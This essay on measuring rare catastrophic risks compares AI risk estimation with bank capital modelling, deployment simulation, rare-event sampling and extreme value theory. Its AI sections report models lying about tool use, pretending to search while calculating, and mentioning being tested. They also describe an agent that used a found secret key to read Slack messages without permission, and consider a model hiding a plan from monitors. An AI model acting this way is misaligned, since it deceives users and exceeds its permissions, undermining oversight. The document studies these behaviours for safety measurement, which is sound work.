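The argument from infinite harm counts against every option. If no argument can bring a probability down to zero, every option carries some chance of ruin, including forgoing a technology that might have stopped a pandemic. Comparing one infinite harm with another gives no guidance. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived natural variations for three billion years. Ćirković and colleagues dispute the reliability of this kind of inference from survival. Even if it were reliable,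 it couldn't show that a new technology is safe.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the related objection that a principle sensitive to tiny probabilities would prohibit almost anything. It answers that the objection doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities of disaster people claim are far from tiny. This is a better defence of precaution, but it depends on the probability estimates that the argument from infinite cost was supposed to make unnecessary.

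The principle is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Taleb and colleagues confine it to harm that spreads through a whole system, and they regard the dangers of nuclear energy as comparatively limited. By that test, the risk of a contagious pathogen might justify banning anything that would help someone make it, but the risk of a regional blackout would not justify a similar ban, however many people the blackout killed.

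### Setting a tolerated probability

Other industries do state how much risk they accept. Some limits apply to individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies in a year, and others to societal risk, the chance of one event that kills many people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction to Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, who observed that the two often conflict. The examples below come from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

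| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
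| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

Many regulators require operators to keep reducing a risk that falls between an upper and a lower limit until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that a developer might deploy an AI system on the same grounds, but that the severity side of the calculation would appear infinite if deployment carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe.

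The British and Swiss figures for the same 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000, so science alone evidently doesn't determine them. Even the British figure, one in a million per year, would take about three million years without such an event to confirm by the rule of three, so risk analysts also use models and expert judgement.

Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to set limits of this kind. A company that fixes its limit in advance can't decide after the tests that whatever risk it found is acceptable, and it can compare biological and cyber risks in the same units. But AI has produced little incident data, and a firm limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Companies would then base most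 decisions on capability, which they can measure more reliably than risk.

Companies have mostly adopted the second half of that advice. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposed that developers eventually express their risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, and found no developer that did so. Later that year, all twelve companies in the review by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, a phrase that identifies the right danger but sets no enforceable number.

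Some developers instead measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. This can be sensible, since the internet and textbooks also help attackers. But the baseline may be a competitor's model or the developer's own previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each release adds little risk over the previous one while the total keeps rising.

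The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further than most company policies. Companies that sign it commit to stating their criteria for accepting systemic risks and to using them when deciding whether to develop or release a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on what a model can do, but each company chooses which level is acceptable. A company can therefore follow the code without stating what probability of a mass-casualty attack it would accept.

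## How banks estimate losses they have never seen

Banks have to estimate some losses they have never seen. Under Basel II, the international agreement on bank capital published in 2004, a bank could base its capital requirement on its own models. To do so, it had to estimate the probability that each borrower would default, including some governments and large companies that may go decades without defaulting. It also had to estimate losses from frauds, lawsuits and system failures much larger than any it had suffered. Supervisors have since tried several ways of producing these estimates, and some have lasted much longer than others.

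### Loan portfolios with no defaults

Two paragraphs of Basel II seemed to rule these portfolios out. One required banks to compare their estimates regularly with actual default rates, but a bank with no defaults had little to compare. The other required banks to base their estimates on experience and evidence, not pure judgement. Lenders feared that supervisors would make them use a cruder method for a large share of their assets.

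In its newsletter *Validation of low-default portfolios in the Basel II Framework* (2005), the Basel Committee said that a shortage of defaults would not automatically disqualify a portfolio, but the bank would still have to rank its borrowers correctly and produce reasonably accurate estimates. The committee conceded that back-testing might provide little evidence, and it suggested substitutes. Banks could pool their data or merge similar grades. Where outside support had kept borrowers from defaulting, they could use a fall to the lowest rating as a proxy for default. They could also compare their ratings with agency ratings, bond prices and expert opinion. The committee declined to say which of these worked best, and the list appears almost unchanged in its *Credit risk* (2026).

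One item on the list, a purely statistical one, lets a bank put an estimate's upper bound into the capital formula when the estimate itself is too unreliable to use. In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche (2005) worked out how to calculate that bound when no borrower has defaulted. In its simplest form, their "most prudent estimation" assumes that defaults are independent and that the bank has ranked its borrowers correctly.

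Their example has 800 borrowers: 100 in grade A, the safest, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C. Nobody defaults in a year. Grade A is at least as safe as the others, so the worst that can be true of it is that all three grades are equally risky. All 800 borrowers then count as evidence about grade A, and its upper bound p at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^800 = 0.05

This gives an upper bound of 0.37% for grade A, by the same calculation as the rule of three. The bound for grade B is 0.43%, based on its own 400 borrowers and the 300 in grade C. The bound for grade C is 0.99%, based only on its own borrowers, because a clean record among safer borrowers puts no limit on the risk of the weakest ones. Together, the bounds imply about five defaults a year in a portfolio that had none. If all three were the true default rates, the chance of a year without defaults would be only 0.6%, so the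 combined estimate is far more cautious than its 95% confidence level suggests.

Under the ranking rule, a developer's newest and most capable model is usually in the position of grade C, so failed attempts to misuse older, safer models put no upper bound on its risk.

Real defaults aren't independent, because a recession hits many borrowers at once. Pluto and Tasche therefore repeated the calculation with the model behind Basel II's own capital formula. A borrower defaults if the change in the value of its assets, V, falls below a threshold, where

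V = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

S is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, ξ is the borrower's own luck, and ρ sets how much the economy matters. Here ρ is 0.12, the lowest value in the Basel II formula for companies. In a good year even risky borrowers survive, so a year without defaults is weaker evidence that borrowers are safe. If every grade C borrower had a 2.78% chance of default and defaults were independent, a year without defaults would occur about once in 4,700 years. With the shared factor, it would occur about once in 20 years, so 2.78% is the new 95% upper bound on the default probability.

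| Confidence level | Grade A, using all 800 borrowers | Grade C, using its own 300 | Grade C with correlated defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09% | 0.23% | 0.37% |
| 75% | 0.17% | 0.46% | 0.92% |
| 90% | 0.29% | 0.76% | 1.89% |
| 95% | 0.37% | 0.99% | 2.78% |
| 99% | 0.57% | 1.52% | 5.30% |
| 99.9% | 0.86% | 2.28% | 9.84% |

The figures for grade C range from 0.23% to 9.84%, though all come from the same 300 borrowers and the same clean year. After five clean years, the correlated 95% bound for grade C drops sharply, to 0.37%, if the state of the economy in one year is almost unrelated to its state four years later. Pluto and Tasche described the choice of such parameters as partly "a matter of taste".

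They also felt that confidence levels below 95% seemed more appropriate, but data can't determine the right level. A high level makes the bank hold more capital against safe borrowers, who may then pay more for their loans, while a low level leaves it with less capital if the clean record was luck. Someone has to weigh these effects, and in banking the supervisor makes the final decision. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) uses a prior instead of a confidence level. If the prior treats every default probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 800 borrowers with no defaults give an average estimate of 0.12%, but the choice of that prior is also a judgement.

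The method gives odd results once a few defaults appear. With two defaults in grade B and one in grade C, grade A's 95% bound rises to 0.97%, even though no grade A borrower defaulted. The estimate for every grade also exceeds the portfolio's actual default rate of 0.375%. Pluto and Tasche acknowledge that scaling the estimates down to match that rate would remove all the caution.

Banks still use the method, which Grigutis (2023) calls "widely used" in *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*. Supervisors, however, became warier of modelling these borrowers. When the Basel Committee planned to stop such modelling, a banking trade association called the committee's definition of low-default portfolios "arbitrary" in an article carried by the data company Credit Benchmark (2017). Under the later reforms, as Credit Benchmark describes them, banks may still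 estimate default probabilities for some of these borrowers, but the estimates may not fall below a fixed minimum. Like a high confidence level, the minimum helps prevent estimates that are too low, and it is plainly a policy choice.

### The worst year in a thousand

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It covers rogue traders, hacked computers and fines. Compared with lending risk, it is more like the harms that worry AI developers, because a single extreme event can cause more loss than all the others combined.

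Basel II let banks model operational risk themselves under its Advanced Measurement Approach, and US regulators required their largest banks to do so. Each bank had to hold enough capital to cover its losses in the worst year in 1,000, although many had no more than 10 or 15 years of data (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015, *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*). A typical model had one probability distribution for the number of losses in a year and another for the size of each loss. The bank drew from both to simulate many years, then used the total loss that only one simulated year in 1,000 exceeded as its estimate.

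The estimate depended almost entirely on the shape of the size distribution beyond the largest loss in the data. Extreme value theory studies this part of a distribution. Suppose a bank has ten losses a year with a median of $100,000, and their sizes follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). If sigma, the width of that curve, is 2, the loss exceeded on average once in a thousand years is about $170 million. If sigma is 2.5, it is about $1.1 billion.

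Ames and colleagues found this problem in a real bank's records, which they disguised. Many versions of the model fitted the data almost equally well but implied capital of $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion. Small changes in the data could move the estimate from one figure to another. The outliers, which statisticians often remove to stabilise a model, may have been the most informative observations here.

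Back-testing couldn't show which figure was right. If losses exceeded a bank's thousand-year figure an average of once every 100 years, ten times as often as they should, the bank would still have an 86% chance of seeing no such loss in 15 years.

Pooling loss records gave banks more data but also created problems. A consortium called ORX had collected about 350,000 losses of more than €20,000 from 65 firms. To protect its members, it removed the story behind each loss and left only the region, business line and type of event. Fines for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, could therefore drive the capital requirements of banks that had no part in setting it. Regulators were very sceptical of requests to exclude such losses. Ames and colleagues write that what was "data enrichment" for one bank was "data infection" for another. Commerzbank once blamed a lower capital ratio on other banks'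 losses in external databases, according to GlobalCapital's *The madness of operational risk*.

Banks also asked their experts to imagine losses that hadn't happened yet. These discussions often produced good ideas for controlling risks. But experts could reduce the capital their bank had to hold by predicting small losses, so US regulators distrusted the results, and banks widely believed that a scenario could raise their capital requirement but never lower it. Regulators were also suspicious of evidence that controls had improved. After a disaster, a bank might fix the weakness that caused it and still face a higher requirement, because the loss remained in the data.

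At eight large US banks in 2014, operational risk accounted for a median of 24% of risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements are based. Two years earlier, the average at 16 banks in Europe, Australia and Canada was 13%. Ames and colleagues thought more conservative models explained the gap better than greater risk did. They suggested estimating a milder loss, such as the worst year in 20, and letting regulators multiply it. This would separate the estimate, which data can support, from the multiplier, which regulators have to choose.

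The Basel Committee went further and proposed abolishing the approach in its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016). It said the models' complexity and the wide range of modelling practices had made banks hard to compare and eroded confidence in their capital ratios. Basel III, the successor to Basel II, uses a standard formula based on a bank's accounts and its own past losses. The formula doesn't estimate the thousand-year loss any better, but it gives similar banks similar capital requirements.

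American regulators have been slower to change. Their 2026 proposals would drop the advanced approaches and standardise the treatment of operational risk, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). EconoTimes reported in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) that the Federal Reserve was still preparing its final rules on 1 December.

### Working backwards from a disaster

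An ordinary stress test starts with a scenario, such as a deep recession, and estimates what the bank would lose. In the US the results affect capital requirements, and in September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) changed its test partly to make those requirements less volatile. A reverse stress test assumes the bank has failed, or at least suffered a crippling loss, and works backward to identify possible causes.

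For its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the European Central Bank told 110 banks to assume a loss that each could bear without failing. The loss had to lower the ratio of a bank's core capital to its risk-weighted assets by at least three percentage points. In past European banking crises, the median fall in a year was about 2.25 to 2.5 points. Each bank then had to find geopolitical events that could cause such a loss, trace their effects through its loans, income and funding, and explain how it would respond. It couldn't assume any new government support.

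The banks' scenarios varied widely. About a quarter included a conflict in the Middle East, and 86 banks listed cyberattacks among the likely disruptions to their operations. The ECB pointed out that some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose that much capital, which could mean either that they were safer or that their models responded too weakly. It also criticized several banks for projecting little strain on their funding despite the heavy loss. Many planned to recover in the same ways, with 59% intending to suspend or cut dividends and 40% to sell loan portfolios or other assets. Such sales would raise less money if many banks tried them at once.

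None of this produces a probability. The ECB asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, which is not necessarily the most likely one.

The method suits AI well. For an agent to kill people by shutting down a power grid, it must reach the control systems, nobody must stop it, and the operators must fail to restore power in time. A developer and an electricity company can investigate each of those steps now, such as by checking whether the agent's login works on the control network and whether staff can still run the grid by hand. They may find a way the disaster could happen without knowing how likely it is. But they can only work backwards through the sequences of events they think of, and they may handle even known connections poorly. Many banks did so with the link between capital and funding, even though past crises had shown how closely the two are connected.

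### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose a bank lends $1 million to each of 800 borrowers and expects 0.37% of them, or about three, to default each year, but the true rate is 1%. Even if the bank recovers nothing from the borrowers who default, it loses about $8 million a year instead of $3 million. If it has capital of $64 million, or 8% of its loans, it can absorb the difference, correct the estimate and keep lending.

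This is why a rough upper bound can be good enough for a bank. An AI developer can buy insurance or set money aside for victims, but neither can undo a mass-casualty attack. If the developer underestimates the success rate of serious attempts by the same factor, people die as a result.

Capital is a poor remedy for some bank losses. The analyst Karen Petrou compares operational failure to a power cut, in which money won't help anyone to see. "What you actually need is a generator," she says in Federal Financial Analytics' *Operational risk emerging as linchpin of Basel capital debate*. She argues in *Why the Operational Risk Capital Rules Make No Sense* that capital merely duplicates good contingency planning. That is right about a blackout but goes too far for fines and fraud, where money does cover the loss.

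A bank with no defaults of its own can also use records of corporate defaults, which go back to 1920, to find out how often similar companies have failed elsewhere. AI developers have no such history. They could pool what they know about serious attempts, but those attempts would involve different models and safeguards, and ORX's members found it hard to judge whether shared records were relevant once the details had been removed.

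Pooling and benchmarking make little sense without comparable cases. The method called most prudent estimation also needs comparable trials. A developer can calculate its upper bound without holding any capital, but would have nothing to absorb the harm if the bound proved too low. Banks fitted operational-risk models to comparable losses and used the results to set capital, so these models needed both. An ordinary stress test measures whether a bank's capital buffer is large enough, so it has no direct equivalent where money can't repair the harm. Reverse stress testing needs neither capital nor comparable cases. People who know the system well work backward from a clear description of the disaster to a list of routes to close.

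## Simulated deployments and sampling for rare failures

AI developers have no history of catastrophes, but they have many records of lesser misbehaviour. Chatbots invent facts, claim to have used tools they didn't use and sometimes answer requests they should refuse. These failures are common enough that a developer can forecast their rates before a release and check the forecasts afterwards. OpenAI does this with a method it calls deployment simulation, the closest AI equivalent of a bank's back-test. Other researchers estimate the rates of much rarer failures by making them more common in a test and then correcting for the increase.

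### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model. The researchers cut each conversation off just after a user message, removing the old model's reply and everything after it, and the new model writes a reply instead. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and an AI grader counts the known kinds. If 100 replies in 100,000 contain an invented fact, the researchers forecast the same rate for the new model after release. Once it is released, they run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates.

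The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and made forecasts for three releases in the GPT-5 series. The sample left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and any conversation with a file attached. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards, when they had made the simulation more realistic but had not yet looked at the real rates.

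OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be forecast as either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much better than that and some much worse.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
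|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Complying with requests about violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

When the rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, were correct in 7 of 13. Across all the tracked kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was correct 84% of the time.

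The simulation was about as accurate overall as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 behaviours. It did better on large changes, and was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about before a release.

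The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming the rate would stay the same would have been off by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and live environments rather than changes in what users asked. They calculate that a perfect copy of the live environment would have reduced the worst error to about 2.5-fold, which is encouraging because engineers can improve the simulation.

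The method meets most of the conditions that made the trading back-test work, since the developer states a rate, collects many comparable trials and can tolerate the failures it counts. But OpenAI estimates that it can't measure rates below about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. They add that a model with new tools may fail in ways that old conversations never trigger, and they want developers to keep investing in other methods for such risks.

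The shortage is even worse for harms that must never occur. If one query in a hundred million begins a serious attempt at mass murder, as in the earlier illustration, a sample of 1.3 million replies has about a 1% chance of including one.

Outside auditors can run a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Replaying 100,000 of these conversations produced forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the behaviours most closely tied to agents, which the old conversations hardly cover.

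Agents are harder to simulate. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another AI imitate the responses of files, websites and other tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. A monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none at the highest level, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, no flags in 54,218 tasks puts an upper limit of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of such flags. The limit applies only to similar tasks, and the monitor might miss a plan that the model concealed. In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning also mentioned being tested, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI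 warns against reading the results as a direct measure of safety outside the company, but it still uses deployment simulation, according to *How we measure alignment* (2026).

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Failures far too rare for the simulation to detect still matter, because people use these models so heavily. As *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, events that testers would almost never see can occur regularly after release.

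Wu and Hilton (2024) set out the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied a harmless output: how often very small models, given random text, would choose one particular token (a word or part of a word) next. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find the true rates and picked tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

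Importance sampling did best. Testers draw samples from a distribution in which failures are common, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to some question once in 10,000 tries. In 500 tries, testers would have only a 5% chance of seeing one. They therefore build an altered version of the model that gives the same harmful replies one time in ten, or about 50 times in 500 tries. Each of these replies is 1,000 times likelier under the altered version than under the original, so each counts as a thousandth of a failure. The weighted total is 0.05 failures in 500 tries, or 1 in 10,000.

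In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this with five open models and 313 harmful questions. They made the altered versions by shifting the models' internal activations towards unsafe answers. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing did.

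The method's weak point is the choice of altered model. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, one of which accounts for 99% of its failures. If the altered version fails almost only in the other way, testers will see plenty of failures and weight them correctly, but they will still usually report a rate 100 times too low. Occasionally a failure of the more common kind will appear with an enormous weight, and the estimate will jump. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. It is particularly worrying for catastrophic failures, because testers are likely to build the altered version around failures they have already imagined.

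Yang and colleagues train the altered model to produce the failure while penalising it for straying too far from the original. They estimated rates as low as one in a billion, and for events rarer than one in 10 million their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. Their models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller model, 95% of their estimates for such events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They repeatedly shift sampling effort towards half-written replies that seem more likely to end in the failure.

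Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from a model's internal activations, which doesn't require finding a failure, but this did worse than importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that one version treats two parts of the model's internal state as independent when they may only be uncorrelated, which can bias the result. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling is likely to fail whenever the search for failing inputs fails.

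### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Subset simulation, a method from engineering, breaks a small probability into a chain of larger ones. Suppose that one random prompt in 10,000 makes a model write more than 20,000 tokens. A tester who tries 1,000 prompts will probably see no such reply, but can pick out the 100 prompts with the longest replies. The tester makes small random changes to those prompts and keeps a change only if the reply stays at least as long as the shortest of the 100. The procedure keeps the sample representative of prompts in that range. After 900 more tries, the tester has 1,000 prompts from the top tenth, and the longest tenth of their replies belong to the top hundredth. The tester repeats this twice more, and in the last set a tenth of the replies exceed 20,000 tokens:

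0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

This takes 3,700 tries. With direct sampling, the tester would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one such reply.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method needs only the models' replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems. For Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the last set passed 20,000 tokens, which puts the probability of exceeding that length at roughly 1 in 3,000.

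Errors multiply along the chain, so if the estimate at every step is 20% too high, four steps give a result about twice the true value. Eshra and colleagues checked four of their estimates against direct sampling and found close agreement, but they make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

A bigger obstacle for grave harms is that the method needs a measure that rises as the model gets closer to the failure. Reply length is ideal, because a reply of 8,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than one of 800. But whether an agent deletes important data is a yes-or-no event, and Yang and colleagues point out that such events give a search no intermediate values to follow. An AI judge could score replies about pathogens for how dangerous they seem, but the search would then move towards whatever the judge scores highly, which might be alarming text that would be useless in a laboratory.

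### Which questions the probabilities answer

Every one of these figures is relative to a reference distribution, and the distributions have little in common.

| Study | Reference distribution | What counts as a failure | Lowest rates studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Recent ChatGPT conversations | 20 kinds of misbehaviour | About 1 in 200,000 |
| Wu and Hilton | Random strings of tokens | Choosing one particular token | 1 in a billion |
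| Angell and colleagues | A model's possible replies to one question | A reply that an AI judge calls harmful | 5 in a trillion, but checked only down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | A model's possible replies to one prompt | Certain tokens and other checkable features | 1 in a billion |
| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary | Very long or repetitive replies | About 1 in 4,300 |

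Only the ChatGPT conversations resemble what users send. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities should be read "not as estimates of deployment prevalence" but as controlled measures for comparing models. Building the artificial prompts from a different model's vocabulary changed some results by up to a factor of 100. Both figures can be correct, because they apply to different sets of prompts.

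Rewording a question can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another AI produce 25 plain rewrites of nearly every harmful question, with no attempt to trick the model. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the model Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%, so a developer that measured only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk. They also use their estimates and extreme value statistics to forecast the risk from the worst question in a larger set.

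These estimates are difficult to check at the very low rates that matter. Angell and colleagues report one estimate of five in a trillion, but they had only 10,000 direct samples per question to compare it with. Wu and Hilton could confirm rates near one in a billion because their models were tiny and took little compute to run. For a large model, the case for trusting such an estimate depends mostly on whether the method worked on small models and whether its assumptions carry over. In banking terms, that is a judgement about conceptual soundness rather than outcomes analysis.

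### From a bad reply to a harm

All of these methods count outputs. The simulation's forecast for replies that comply with requests about violent crime was exactly right, at 15.9 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion replies a day would include about 159,000 of these. Far fewer AI-assisted violent crimes take place, so nearly all of these replies must not lead to violence. An accurate forecast of bad replies is therefore little help in estimating the number of attacks.

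For a novice planning a biological attack, the risk per attempt depends on the probability that the novice obtains dangerous help and the probability that this help turns a failed attack into a successful one. The sampling methods help estimate the first, but the rate per reply can understate it because the novice can ask many times. If 1 in 10,000 replies is harmful, someone who asks 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, assuming the tries are independent and the account stays open. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely reply to each question, the model Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of their questions harmfully. After 10,000 tries at each question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

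Sampling from the model cannot estimate the second probability, however large the sample. A reply that a judge calls harmful may be inaccurate, or may repeat information found in any library. The graders in OpenAI's simulation could also miss real harm, because they label one reply at a time and an attacker could assemble a plan from many replies that each look acceptable.

The gap between output and harm is narrower for agents, because their outputs are actions. In one of the replayed tasks, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a service's secret key and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system, without asking permission. This would have been a real breach on a live system. Even so, an agent could bring down a power grid only if it could reach the grid's controls and the operators couldn't stop it in time.

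The drop from 73 serious flags to 34 is good evidence that Astra oversteps less often than its predecessor on this kind of work. Whether it is also half as likely to disable a power grid depends on what would cause it to do so. If the cause were the same overeagerness that leads an agent to borrow a key, both risks might well have fallen. But a model that was hiding a plan could have good reason to behave well on routine coding tasks.

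## Extrapolating from the worst cases seen to worse ones

Tail extrapolation, unlike most of the sampling methods, does not need any version of the model to produce the failure during the test. It uses the pattern of the most extreme observations to estimate how often events more extreme than any observed will occur. Engineers use it to decide how high to build a sea wall, and banks used it to estimate once-in-a-thousand-year losses in their operational-risk models. Researchers have now applied it to language models, hoping to forecast the worst reply in a large deployment from a small test in which nothing went badly wrong.

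### Three shapes for the largest value

Suppose an electricity company records how many homes lose power in each fault on its network and picks out the largest fault of every year. These yearly maxima have a distribution of their own, and extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies it. The central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. It assumes that the faults are independent and all come from the same distribution. If the distribution of the largest fault, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as the number of faults grows, that shape must belong to one of three families. One formula covers all three. The chance that the rescaled maximum is at most x is

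exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

The shape parameter is ξ (xi). If ξ is negative, the maximum follows a Weibull distribution and fault size has an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the maximum follows a Gumbel distribution, in which fault size has no limit but large faults become rare exponentially fast. When fault sizes are normally or exponentially distributed, their maximum approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. If ξ is positive, the maximum follows a Fréchet distribution, and very large faults are much more common.

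Yearly maxima waste data, because the second-largest fault of a bad year may be bigger than the largest of a quiet one. Analysts therefore often use every fault above some high threshold u instead. Pickands, Balkema and de Haan showed that for most familiar distributions, the sizes above a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

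Here σ sets the scale, and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ).

Extrapolating from the worst cases seen to worse ones requires an assumption about the part of the distribution that nobody has seen. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) explains why. Machine-learning methods are very good at filling gaps between data points, but their predictions are arbitrary outside the range of the data.

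### One threshold, four answers

Suppose that 1% of faults cut off more than 10,000 homes and that the scale σ is 5,000 homes. The company wants to know the size that only one fault in a million exceeds. That is 10,000 times rarer than one in a hundred, so the answer, in thousands of homes, is

10 + (5/ξ) × (10,000^ξ − 1)

| ξ | Family | Homes cut off by the 1-in-10,000 fault | Homes cut off by the 1-in-a-million fault |
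|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Weibull | 25,000 | 31,000 |
| 0 | Gumbel | 33,000 | 56,000 |
| 0.2 | Fréchet | 48,000 | 143,000 |
| 0.5 | Fréchet | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

When ξ is −0.2, no fault can cut off more than 35,000 homes. When ξ is zero, each tenfold increase in rarity adds about 11,500 homes. When ξ is 0.5, each tenfold increase multiplies the number of homes by about 3.2.

The company can seldom tell from its records which row is right. If it has recorded 10,000 faults, about 100 of them are above the threshold. The standard error of the usual estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of faults above the threshold, so here it is about 0.1. If the company estimated ξ as zero, its 95% confidence interval would be roughly −0.2 to 0.2, and its answer could be anything from 31,000 to 143,000 homes even if it knew σ exactly. Halving the interval would take 40,000 faults. With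 only 1,000 faults, ten of them above the threshold, the company couldn't rule out any of the four rows.

The size of the largest fault doesn't settle the value of ξ either. If ξ were zero, there would be a 90% chance that the largest of 100 faults above the threshold would cut off between 28,000 and 48,000 homes, and the company should also expect the largest to cut off about 48,000 if ξ is 0.2.

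Lowering the threshold would give the company more data, but smaller faults may follow a different pattern from large ones. Knowledge from outside the data can help more. For example, if the network serves only 200,000 homes, the figure in the last row is impossible.

### Forecasts that people could check

The Maeslant Barrier, at the mouth of the Rhine, closes when a storm surge raises the water at Rotterdam more than 3 metres above mean sea level. *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier* (van den Brink and de Goederen, 2017) starts from an estimate of one closure in ten years. Engineers can check that estimate within a working lifetime, because if it were right, there would be only a 5% chance of going 30 years without a closure.

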